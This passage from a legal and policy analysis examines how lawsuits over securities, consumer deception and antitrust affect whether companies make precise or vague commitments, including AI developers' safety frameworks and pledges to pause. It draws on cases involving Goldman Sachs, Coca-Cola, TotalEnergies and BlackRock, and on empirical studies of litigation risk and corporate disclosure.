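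Few shareholders read a bank's statement about its clients before buying its shares, so most could not prove that they relied on it directly. American courts therefore presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects all public information, including any false statement, and that anyone who buys at that price relies on the statement indirectly. A company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

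Goldman's shareholders argued that its statements about putting clients first had kept the share price from falling, a theory known as inflation maintenance. They did not claim that the price rose when Goldman made the statements. They inferred the size of the effect from how far the price fell when the truth came out. That inference is reasonable if the later news directly contradicts the earlier statement, but it becomes weaker as the statement becomes more general. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave an example in the Supreme Court's opinion. If a company says "we have faith in our business model" and later reports poor quarterly earnings, the shares may fall because of the earnings, even if the earlier remark never supported the price.

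The Supreme Court agreed with Goldman in June 2021 that judges must consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price. It also ruled, against Goldman, that the company, not the shareholders, must persuade the judge on that question. Willamette Law Online's *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) reports that no justice disputed the first point, but three disagreed with the second.

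In August 2023 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found that Goldman had met that burden and ended the class action. Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Decertifies Investor Class in Long-Running Class Certification Dispute* (2023) attributes the result to the mismatch between Goldman's general statements and the specific news about Abacus. The shareholders permanently dropped their claims that November, 13 years after suing, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Helps Goldman Sachs End $13 Billion Securities Class Action*. Goldman had paid the SEC $550 million in 2010, but that was for omitting a particular fact from the Abacus marketing.

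The ruling gives a publicly traded company a reason to prefer general language about safety. If Anthropic's shares fell after Claude caused a serious accident, the company could argue that the accident moved the price and that the statement "we care about safety" never affected it. That argument would be harder to make if Anthropic had said it ran a particular test and the accident revealed that it hadn't.

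### Environmental claims and consumers

Vague language is easier to challenge under consumer protection law because nobody has to show that it affected a share price. The central issue is usually whether the message as a whole would mislead an ordinary person.

Coca-Cola told the public that "our planet matters" and set goals such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and using at least 50 per cent recycled material by 2030. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued in Washington, D.C., alleging that these statements misrepresented a company that produces vast amounts of plastic waste. The trial judge dismissed the case because she thought that the statements were aspirations and that the group could not combine them to create a misleading impression that none of them gave alone.

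The D.C. Court of Appeals, the city's highest court, disagreed on both points in August 2024. It held that the local consumer statute has no exception for aspirational statements. It also said that a stated goal can mislead if it implies that the company is making serious efforts when it is not, and that a court must consider the statements together. The court sent the case back without deciding whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. That December, Coca-Cola replaced its packaging goals with less demanding ones, including 35 to 40 per cent recycled material by 2035, but did not attribute the change to the lawsuit.

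The D.C. court's approach is very different from the Ninth Circuit's in Hewlett-Packard. Part of the difference is that a recycling target, unlike an ethics code, contains a number and a date. But the D.C. court was also willing to consider phrases such as "our planet matters" as part of the overall impression, much as the FTC does.

European courts have gone further and ruled against companies after considering the evidence. In March 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that 15 of 19 environmental claims by the Dutch airline KLM were misleading. Some vaguely suggested that customers could help make flying more sustainable. The court thought others overstated how much measures such as planting trees and using alternative fuels reduced the harm from flying. KLM had already withdrawn the advertisements, so the court did not order a correction. It also allowed KLM to keep advertising flights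 without a warning that flying is not sustainable, but required any environmental claims to be honest and concrete.

In October 2025 a Paris court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies in a case brought by Greenpeace France and other groups. TotalEnergies had told consumers on its website that it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 and was a major player in the energy transition. The court found this misleading because the company did not explain that it was also investing in more oil and gas production. It ordered TotalEnergies to remove the statements or pay €10,000 a day, and to display the judgment on its website, but awarded each group only €8,000 in damages. The judges rejected complaints about the company's statements on natural gas and biofuels because they did not regard them as advertising to consumers. The California Supreme Court had made a similar distinction for Nike's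 opinions on globalisation.

TotalEnergies lost because its 2050 target misled people about what the company was doing in 2025, even though the target itself could not yet be false. A 2024 European Union directive, which member states had to apply from September 2026, makes this approach more explicit by banning companies from advertising a future environmental goal unless they have published a detailed, realistic plan that an independent expert regularly checks. It also bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate excellent environmental performance, so vague wording can itself be a violation. The directive does not cover claims about AI safety.

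Under Australian law, a company that makes a statement about the future needs reasonable grounds for it and must produce some evidence of those grounds if challenged. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder group, sued the gas producer Santos in 2021 over its claim to have a clear and credible plan to reach net zero emissions by 2040. The group alleged that the plan depended on undisclosed assumptions about carbon capture and hydrogen, and objected to Santos calling natural gas a clean fuel. At the trial, which began in late 2024, Santos had to defend the internal work behind its target. An AI developer that promised safeguards by a certain date could also have to produce the internal work behind its promise.

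### Two sentences from OpenAI

No court has ruled on either of the following sentences, so this application of the cases is analysis.

In its August 2025 post on threats and self-harm, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". Like Nike's statements about wages, this is a precise statement about the company's own operations. OpenAI could easily check it, and it was relevant to anyone deciding whether to confide in ChatGPT. If company records showed that staff were sending such cases to the police at the time, a state attorney general would have a strong deception claim. The word "currently" left OpenAI free to change its practice, but if it did so without updating the post, the sentence could mislead later readers. An investor would find it harder to sue over the sentence, because it would be difficult to show that it had affected the value of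 OpenAI's shares.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a system with High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The word "must" makes this rule firmer than Hewlett-Packard's code, and the rule concerns a particular decision, but it is vague because it doesn't define "sufficiently". An investor who sued over it would probably face the objection that defeated the shareholders in Goldman, because news of an accident would be much more specific than the promise.

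BP's experience suggests how a claimant might get around the vagueness. BP's claim of "good progress" could be tested because a panel had listed what the company needed to do. A claimant could similarly compare the sentence with the findings of OpenAI's internal safety committee if the committee had found the safeguards insufficient and the company's leaders had released the model anyway without telling the public. The claimant would then not need to ask a judge to decide how much safety is enough. OpenAI could still answer that its leaders had the final say.

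A consumer claim would also depend on where the sentence appeared. If it was in a technical framework that few customers read, OpenAI could argue, as Nike did, that it was contributing to a public debate. If OpenAI put the same words in an advertisement beside a picture of a family using ChatGPT, a court following the Coca-Cola ruling could consider what the whole advertisement led people to believe.

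## Climate alliances and diversity pledges: attacked for having promised

Nike, BP and TotalEnergies were accused of conduct that did not match their words. Republican state officials instead attacked insurers, banks and fund managers for the promises they made by joining climate alliances. The officials argued that keeping those promises could be illegal, because competitors who commit to the same goal may be restricting supply together. A pension saver and several groups of shareholders brought related claims over social and environmental goals. The competition argument could also be used against AI developers, since Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down if its competitors did.

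### How the three alliances came apart

Members of the alliances promised to help cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero, the point at which removals from the atmosphere balance any remaining emissions.

| Alliance | What members pledged to bring to net zero by 2050 | Largest membership | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | The activities they insure | 30 | Replaced by a discussion forum in April 2024 |
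| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Their lending and investments | Nearly 150 | Closed in October 2025 |
| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | All the assets they manage | More than 325 | Suspended in January 2025; dropped the 2050 commitment that October |

The insurers' alliance collapsed first. Eight European companies founded it in 2021, and no US insurer ever joined, according to S&P Global. Munich Re, one of the founders, left on 31 March 2023. Carrier Management (2023) reported that 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members on 15 May, blaming the alliance for rising insurance and gas prices. ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds* quotes them as "concerned with the legality of your commitments to collaborate with other insurers". Membership fell from 30 in March to 14 by 7 June, and the last count in Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*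 was 11.

The six largest American banks left the banking alliance between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, and Canadian banks soon followed. The remaining members relaxed the rules but still voted to close the alliance, which at its peak represented more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025). BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left the fund managers' group in January 2025. The group suspended its activities shortly afterwards (ESG Dive, 2025) and later stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

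### Texas v. BlackRock: pledges as evidence of a common plan

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Two more states joined the following January. Together the three firms owned between 8 and 34 per cent of each of nine American coal producers. The states alleged that the firms had used their shares to make the producers mine less coal, and that this had raised energy prices.

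Hanawalt and Fitch (2026) observe that most commentary has focused on the states' novel claim under Section 7 of the Clayton Act. That section forbids buying or using shares in a way that may substantially lessen competition, but exempts passive investors. The states also sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Sherman Act claim is more directly relevant to joint pledges because the states must prove that the firms agreed with one another.

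Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed on 1 August 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage he had to assume the states' allegations were true. On the Clayton Act claim, he relied on allegations that the firms joined climate initiatives whose goals implied less coal, repeated those goals in public, and then voted their shares or met coal executives to advance them. He found it plausible that they "did what they publicly said they were going to do".

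Judge Kernodle found the Sherman Act claim harder, calling it "a close call". The states had no direct evidence of an agreement, such as a recorded conversation. They argued that joining the initiatives was itself direct evidence, but Kernodle disagreed. He reasoned that a firm that signs makes a commitment to the public, which is "not necessarily a commitment by Defendants to each other".

Kernodle nevertheless accepted membership as circumstantial evidence of an agreement. BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the asset managers' initiative on the same day, and State Street a few weeks later. Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement, because competitors often respond to the same events in the same way. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make independent action less likely. Kernodle found three: a shared moral motive to fight climate change, a shared financial motive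 in higher coal profits, and an alleged plan to make the producers disclose their future output. He added that good intentions do not excuse an antitrust violation.

The firms said that the states had no example of them telling a coal company to cut production, according to Claims Journal (2025). They compared the initiatives to trade associations, which competitors may lawfully join, and pointed to statements that they would keep acting independently. The firms also acted differently from one another, as Vanguard never joined Climate Action 100+, an initiative the other two belonged to. Kernodle answered that a trade association leaves its members free to ignore its recommendations, whereas these initiatives had asked for commitments. He left the question of how far the firms had actually bound themselves for later.

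The economic evidence is also disputed. The states compared 2019 with 2022, when the producers' output was 18 to 19 per cent lower and prices were more than 20 per cent higher. The firms preferred to start from 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand, and on that basis output rose. The states' best evidence is that privately owned mines in one region increased production by 6 per cent from 2019 to 2022. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that listed companies face extra costs and disclosure duties. It also objects that the states treat pledges to reduce emissions as pledges to reduce coal. That objection is weaker for coal than for most products, since a coal company has few ways to cut emissions without selling less.

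Under Kernodle's reasoning, a firm that signed a pledge and ignored it would have a better antitrust defence than one that followed it, but environmental groups could sue it for misleading the public. BlackRock faces both antitrust and deception claims, because several states also allege that it marketed certain funds as having no environmental or social strategy while voting their shares to advance its climate goals. Kernodle let the deception claims proceed under the laws of four states.

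Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It promised that for five years it would not urge any company to take particular steps to reduce carbon emissions, and would not join organisations that require climate commitments from their members (Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*). State Street called the case "baseless and without merit" (Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million*, 2026). In March, State Street and BlackRock asked the judge to remove claims based on what electricity buyers had paid, arguing that those buyers were too far removed from the coal market (Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*). As of early December 2026, there is no report of a ruling on that request or of a trial.

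Texas may lose interest in the case. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, intends to review every lawsuit Ken Paxton brought. BlackRock has also repaired relations with the state's Republican leaders, who blacklisted it until the summer of 2025. It has invested in data centres and gas plants and given $30 million to train electricians, according to *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026).

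### Whether the law drove members out

The evidence that legal pressure mattered is strongest for the insurers. More than half left their alliance within about ten weeks, and the UN Environment Programme, which had convened it, said that those leaving were "particularly those with significant US business and exposure". But Insurance Journal reported that of the 15 that had left by early June 2023, only Munich Re had publicly explained why. Munich Re cited "material antitrust risks" six weeks before the attorneys general sent their letter. Its explanation is credible because it stayed in a similar alliance of asset owners, whose members held a smaller share of their market.

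The cause is harder to identify for the banks. Goldman Sachs left nine days after Texas filed its suit, but also a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust suits and says that departures accelerated after Trump took office. Some states had also passed laws against doing business with companies that shun fossil fuels, so a bank could lose government work even if no one sued it.

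Financial conditions also contributed to the departures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, high energy prices made oil and gas more profitable, and higher interest rates made wind and solar projects more expensive to finance. The alliances also became less useful as they shrank. When Barclays left in August 2025, it said the banking alliance no longer had enough members to support its work. A lawsuit against a few American firms may therefore have contributed to departures by banks that American states were unlikely to sue.

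BlackRock told clients that its alliance memberships had caused confusion about its practices and led to legal inquiries from public officials. Fund managers also often complained that the alliances' requirements were too prescriptive, according to ESG Today's *BlackRock hits back at Trump administration’s support for case*.

### Spence v. American Airlines: a duty to pension savers

A pension manager can be sued over someone else's climate pledges. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines in 2023 on behalf of employees who saved through its retirement plans. He argued that the airline had let BlackRock vote the plans' shares in support of environmental and social goals instead of the savers' financial interests. Federal pension law requires those who run a plan to act with prudence and with loyalty, which means acting solely in the savers' interests.

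In January 2025, after a trial, Judge Reed O'Connor found that American had been prudent, because it monitored its managers much as other large employers did, but disloyal. BlackRock owned about 5 per cent of American's shares and held some of its debt, and American had climate goals of its own. The judge concluded that these corporate interests had influenced how the airline ran the plans. American's public goals became evidence of a motive, although nobody alleged that it had broken them.

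The savers still received no money, because O'Connor ruled in September 2025 that they had not proved any financial loss. But he ordered American to stop its managers from using the plans' shares for non-financial ends and to add independent members to the committee that oversees the plans. This order may sway other employers more than any other part of the outcome, because a plaintiff can win one without showing that the investments did badly.

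### Target: sued for its goals and boycotted for dropping them

Target, an American retailer, had for years advertised its support for gay and transgender customers. In May 2023 its collection for Pride month provoked a conservative boycott and threats against staff, and the company removed some items. Its sales at established stores and online were 5.4 per cent lower that quarter than a year earlier. Target cited both the reaction to the collection and weaker spending on non-essential goods as reasons.

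Brian Craig, a shareholder represented by the conservative group America First Legal, sued that August. He alleged that Target had told investors its board watched for social and political risks, when the board had considered only the risk of doing too little on diversity and social goals. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in December 2024. The ruling showed that a general warning about customers' reactions might not protect a company that had allegedly ignored the risk of doing too much, though it did not decide whether Target had misled anyone.

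Target ended its diversity goals on 24 January 2025, four days after Trump took office. A Florida police pension fund filed a similar suit a week later, and Florida's state investment board filed another in February. Ending the goals could not affect these claims, which concerned losses investors had already suffered. BlackRock's withdrawal from the alliances did not end the coal case either.

Target also lost customers over the retreat. Black church leaders organised a boycott, pointing out that Target, which is based in Minneapolis, had made large promises to Black employees and suppliers after a police officer murdered George Floyd there in 2020. Comparable sales fell 3.8 per cent in the quarter that ended in early May 2025. Brian Cornell, then Target's chief executive, listed the reaction to the January announcement among the causes, along with tariffs and weak consumer confidence, but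 said the company could not measure the effect of each separately.

Comparisons with competitors offer evidence for both sides. Costco publicly defended its diversity programme and kept growing, which suggests that keeping a promise need not drive shoppers away. But Walmart cut back its programme two months before Target did, and Walmart's comparable American sales rose 4.5 per cent over almost the same quarter. Target also had poorly stocked shelves and sold more clothing and household goods than its competitors, which shoppers tend to postpone buying. Most likely, both boycotts hurt a company that was already struggling, and the second hurt more because so many of Target's customers had believed its promises.

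### Whether companies dropped their goals or stopped talking about them

Greenhushing means keeping environmental goals or results quiet to avoid criticism or lawsuits. It is hard to measure because researchers can't rely on what companies publish to find out what they are doing. In a 2017 study, Font, Elgammal and Lamond compared the audited practices of 31 rural tourism businesses in England's Peak District with their websites and found that the businesses mentioned only 30 per cent of what they did. This was years before the American attacks on climate pledges, and the owners mostly worried that such talk would put customers off.

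The best-known figures for large companies come from South Pole, a Swiss firm that sells carbon credits and advice on climate strategy. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,200 companies and reported that nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum. In a later survey, 58 per cent of companies said they were reducing their climate communications. South Pole benefits if companies believe that silence is a problem they need help with. Its surveys also record what managers said they intended, which may differ from what their companies later published.

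In a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Jiang, Kim and Lu examined what happened to the emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. The companies met 633 targets, missed 88, and stopped reporting on the other 320. Some companies in the last group may have met their targets, but a company that is succeeding has little reason to stop reporting, so many had probably given up. The press covered only three of the missed targets. These targets expired before the Texas suit and most of the other legal attacks, so companies drop goals even when no one is threatening to sue them.

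More recent evidence suggests that most companies that still report their climate targets have not dropped them. In 2025 the accounting firm PwC analysed disclosures by more than 4,000 companies and found that 84 per cent had kept or strengthened their climate commitments. PwC sells advice on such commitments, and its sample excludes companies that had stopped disclosing. Wells Fargo dropped its net-zero goals after leaving the banking alliance, but the other five large American banks still had theirs in March 2025, according to *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* by the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group. The Sierra Club considered those goals too weak to meet international climate targets.

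### Whether AI developers could agree to slow down

AI developers are more exposed under antitrust law than the fund managers because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell competing products themselves, whereas BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned shares in coal producers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat such an arrangement as an agreement between competitors to limit output. Courts usually hold such agreements illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them.

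Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was beneficial, so the engineers could not defend themselves by saying it was harmful in their profession. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

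The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models.

| Arrangement | Antitrust position, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
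| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops its competitors' work |
| Developers agree with one another to pause | Serious risk that a court finds it illegal without considering safety |
| A law requires developers to pause | The problem largely disappears |

The terms that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the clearest evidence that the companies have an agreement. The climate initiatives had a milder form of this problem, since Kernodle distinguished them from trade associations partly because they demanded commitments.

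Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is safe by this measure, because it did not depend on anyone else. OpenAI had announced a pause in September. A claimant could call the two pauses parallel conduct, but they began two months apart and each company gave its own reasons, so the claimant would need plus factors. Kernodle listed signalling among competitors as one, and a public offer to slow down if others do could look like a signal. The FTC has treated public statements this way before. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used an investor call to propose terms on which the company would stop competing on price.

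An offer to pause for safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, particularly if the company asks governments to supervise the pause. The AI users who sued over developers' calls to "pace the frontier" still have to show that the developers did more than share an opinion. Kernodle distinguished a commitment to the public from a commitment to a competitor, which would help the developers, but he was also willing to infer an agreement from pledges and later conduct, which would help the users.

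The Seoul commitments carry less risk because each signatory sets its own danger threshold, and no developer is known to have withheld a model because another signatory did. If several signatories began withholding models together under a shared threshold, the pledge would do more for safety but also be easier to attack.

Legal uncertainty may already be limiting cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggested in Lawfare that fear of regulators may have been why. A company's lawyers also have to consider class actions, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal agencies approve of the arrangement.

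Felstead (2025) surveys possible reforms, including new legislation and safe harbours for safety work. The Justice Department and the FTC have since opened an inquiry into their own guidance on collaboration between competitors. The department's antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep pursuing unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. Developers can already lawfully lobby together for a statute that would slow them all, because the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from petitioning the government together.

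## Does exposure deter commitments or make them more precise?

Exposure can deter commitments or make them more precise, depending on what triggers it. Insurers left their climate alliance under legal pressure, whereas Google published fuller safety reports after campaigners criticised it for a late one. Companies have good reason to promise carefully and then comply if they lose money only by breaking a promise, but they have good reason to say less if they can lose money merely by making one. AI developers face both kinds of exposure. Their safety frameworks have loosened more often than they have tightened, although competition may explain this better than lawsuits do.

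### The cases compared

The last column of the table records what happened after each dispute began. In most cases there is no proof that the dispute caused the change.

| Case | Adversary | Statement | Route | Did the company keep its word? | Result by early December 2026 | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding mission | Elon Musk; two attorneys general | Founding texts | Charitable trust | No court has decided | Musk sued too late; the states obtained binding conditions | OpenAI kept nonprofit control but published vaguer principles |
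| Google's White House and Seoul pledges | Campaigners and British politicians | Promises to test models and report on them | Reputation | Disputed | Bad press, no fine | Google published fuller reports on later models |
| ChatGPT's safety | Florida; bereaved families | Advertising and the Model Spec | Deception; negligence | Disputed | No ruling on the merits | OpenAI widened its criteria for alerting the police and rebuilt the Model Spec around general values |
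| GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | Safety framework | SB 53 | Disputed | No public action by California | OpenAI designated a separate document, with weaker commitments on hacking, for SB 53 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Critics of the company | Safety framework | Reputation | Anthropic withdrew it before it applied | Criticism, no known lawsuit | Anthropic gave outside evaluators access and later delayed a model |
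| Anthropic's military limits | The Pentagon | Usage policy and contract terms | Exclusion as a supply chain risk | Yes | One court ruled for each side | Anthropic kept both limits |
| Warnings of catastrophe | Four nonprofits | Executives' warnings and a prospectus | Unfair competition; nuisance | Not a promise | Pending | No known change |
| Nike's factories | An activist | Factual claims about working conditions | State consumer law | No court decided | Settled for $1.5 million | Nike stopped reporting, then named its factories |
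| Coca-Cola's packaging | An environmental group | Slogans and targets | Local consumer law | No court has decided | An appeals court revived the case | Coca-Cola set less demanding targets |
| Fund managers' climate pledges | Texas and twelve other states | Pledges made through alliances | Antitrust; deception | The antitrust claim says they did | Vanguard settled for $29.5 million; the rest is pending | BlackRock left its net-zero alliance; Vanguard accepted limits on its climate work |

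No court has yet found that any of these AI developers broke a safety promise. Several of the disputes are still new, but a penalty that is never imposed does little to make a promise credible. Meanwhile, two of the clearest losses came when adversaries objected to companies acting on their commitments. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for insisting on its limits, and Vanguard paid nearly twenty times what Nike did.

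The table omits promises that companies kept without anyone objecting, and vague statements that nobody thought worth attacking, so commitments look more dangerous in it than they usually are.

### A simple model

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise to run a certain safety test before every release. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A precise pledge brings the company 10 in customers, staff and goodwill, and costs 6 to honour. A vague statement about caring for safety brings 3 and costs nothing. Silence brings 0.

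If a breach costs the company 4 on average, its best choice is to make the precise pledge and break it, which leaves it with 6, compared with 4 if it honours the pledge. If a breach costs 8, breaking the pledge leaves only 2, so honouring it becomes the best choice. But if precise pledges also attract lawsuits that cost even compliant companies 2, honouring the pledge leaves only 2, and the vague statement becomes the best choice.

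| What the company does | Breach costs 4 | Breach costs 8 | Breach costs 8 and any precise pledge costs 2 in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a precise pledge and honours it | 4 | **4** | 2 |
| Makes a precise pledge and breaks it | **6** | 2 | 0 |
| Makes a vague statement | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exposure therefore makes commitments more precise when the cost comes from breaking them, and deters them when the cost comes from making them at all. With these numbers, honouring the pledge beats breaking it once a breach costs more than 6, the cost of compliance. Vagueness becomes attractive once lawsuits cost a compliant company more than 1. A developer whose customers cared more about safety would tolerate more lawsuits before switching to vague commitments.

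A developer's average loss from a breach also depends on how often outsiders discover it. If the loss is 16 when a breach is discovered, it averages 4 when outsiders discover one breach in four, and 8 when they discover half. Better detection can therefore raise the average loss as much as a bigger fine.

Companies can also be sued over vague statements, as Coca-Cola was. If a company loses 2 to such suits, a vague statement is worth only 1. Honouring a precise pledge is then the best choice again, even for a company that also loses 2 to lawsuits over that pledge.

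### Where the model fits and where it fails

The climate alliances fit the last column of the table. Members faced claims because they had made joint commitments and allegedly acted on them, and many left. Nike's later conduct is closer to the middle column. After a lawsuit over whether its statements were true, it published a list of factories that outsiders could visit, though by then California had also made such lawsuits harder to bring.

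SB 53 is harder to fit to the model. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far smaller than the cost of delaying a major AI model, so if fines were the only deterrent, breaking a framework would often be profitable. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits also deter companies, but nobody has measured by how much. The model also assumes that a company knows whether it is breaking its promise. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI's framework required certain safeguards, and OpenAI may have sincerely believed that it did not.

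The model also omits the option to withdraw a pledge. Anthropic benefited from its promise to pause for more than two years, then dropped it before keeping it required any real sacrifice. Suppose a company gains 6 of the 10 before its pledge requires a sacrifice, and loses 1 in criticism when it withdraws. It ends with 5, more than it would have gained by honouring the pledge. A company can do this without having planned to, because making the promise required little of it at the time.

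Anthropic's conduct towards the Pentagon is harder to explain. The model would have predicted a retreat to vaguer terms once the Pentagon threatened to punish the company for its two limits. Anthropic instead refused to accept "all lawful purposes", the wording OpenAI had agreed to. Perhaps Anthropic's staff and customers valued the limits more than the Pentagon's business, or perhaps its leaders would have refused almost regardless of the consequences. A model that weighs gains against losses can fit either explanation after the fact, which is a weakness in a model meant to predict behaviour.

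Using a single benefit of 10 also ignores that audiences disagree about what they want. Shareholders sued Target over its diversity goals and shoppers boycotted it for dropping them, so no wording would have satisfied both.

Finally, securities law penalises a company that omits an important risk from its prospectus, so Anthropic had to warn investors about catastrophe. Liability for omissions makes companies say more, and it explains much of the disagreement among studies of lawsuits and disclosure.

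### Lawsuits and earnings forecasts

Researchers have studied how the risk of lawsuits affects companies' forecasts of their own earnings. American companies generally choose whether to publish these forecasts, and researchers can count them and measure how precise they are.

Some studies suggest that companies say more when lawsuits are less of a threat. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examined 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies before and after Congress created the safe harbour for forecasts in 1995. More of these companies issued forecasts afterwards, and they issued more on average. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued, and the forecasts were no less accurate. An earlier version of the study, covering 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and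 1996, also found some evidence that forecast ranges became narrower, according to Stanford Business School (1998).

The study had no comparison group unaffected by the new law, so a change in the economy could account for part of the increase. Soon after the law passed, SEC staff spoke to companies, reviewed filings, and concluded that forward-looking disclosure had not significantly improved. Both findings could be right, because the researchers chose industries where the fear of lawsuits was probably strongest.

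Companies also seem to disclose less after a lawsuit. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) followed companies through 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies were less likely to issue forecasts. The forecasts they did issue covered a shorter horizon, were less likely to contain numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did. These forecasts were no less accurate than before, so the companies had apparently not lost the ability to predict their earnings. But lawsuits usually follow bad news, which could itself have made managers more cautious.

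*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) uses changes in state law to try to avoid this problem. In a derivative lawsuit, a shareholder sues a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission first in every case, and boards usually refuse. The paper compares companies incorporated in states with and without such laws, using 30,873 annual observations from 1998 to 2007. On its main measure, companies issued forecasts about 12 per cent more often after such a law took effect. In raw numbers, this was about 29 per cent more forecasts for an average company. The forecast ranges also narrowed, and companies published more bad news and good news.

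The design depends on these laws having reduced lawsuits, and they may not have. *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that the laws had no meaningful effect on derivative lawsuits between 1996 and 2015, and found no evidence that they affected voluntary disclosure. These findings leave the 12 per cent figure in doubt.

Joel Houston and three colleagues found the opposite relationship, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). In 1999 the Ninth Circuit made securities fraud harder to plead in the western states by requiring investors to allege facts suggesting deliberate recklessness. In other states, ordinary recklessness was enough. The researchers compared 467 companies in the western states with 467 similar companies elsewhere, over the four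 years before the ruling and the four years after.

The two groups had forecast about equally often before the ruling. Afterwards, the western companies were about 6 per cent less likely to issue at least one forecast a year. Three years on, they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, against 3.5 for the others. After a Supreme Court decision in 2007 removed most of the legal difference between regions, western companies became more likely to issue forecasts again, which makes a coincidence less likely. *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* (Dong and Zhang, 2019) reports similar results for the quantity and quality of disclosure. It also studied companies in the Ninth Circuit, though, so it probably relied on much the same events.

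### Why the studies disagree

A company can face a lawsuit for saying something that turned out to be wrong or for failing to warn investors. Robinson, Skinner and Wang note that earlier research found evidence that companies fear both kinds of lawsuit, with each fear dominating in different circumstances.

The laws that researchers studied changed the legal risks of forecasting and of staying silent by different amounts. Congress designed the 1995 safe harbour to protect companies that made forecasts, but not companies that failed to warn investors, so it makes sense that companies forecast more. The Ninth Circuit made fraud cases harder to bring over both misleading forecasts and missing warnings. Companies in the western states it covers then had less need to warn investors early about bad results, and they forecast less.

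The same ruling could improve one kind of disclosure while reducing another. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) found that western companies' financial reports became easier to read after the 1999 decision. Perhaps managers who worried less about lawsuits let their lawyers add fewer qualifications.

Rogers and Van Buskirk's results are probably the closest to what AI developers are experiencing, because they concern companies that had been sued. Companies that disclose more may also fare worse once a case begins. *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) reports that, among companies sued after the 1995 reform, those that had disclosed more were more likely to settle. This does not mean that the disclosures caused the settlements, but a general counsel who saw the figures would be unlikely to recommend publishing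 more.

### How far a safety promise resembles a forecast

When a company forecasts its profits or sets a danger threshold, it describes the future and chooses how precise to be. A wider profit range is harder to prove wrong, and so is a vaguer threshold.

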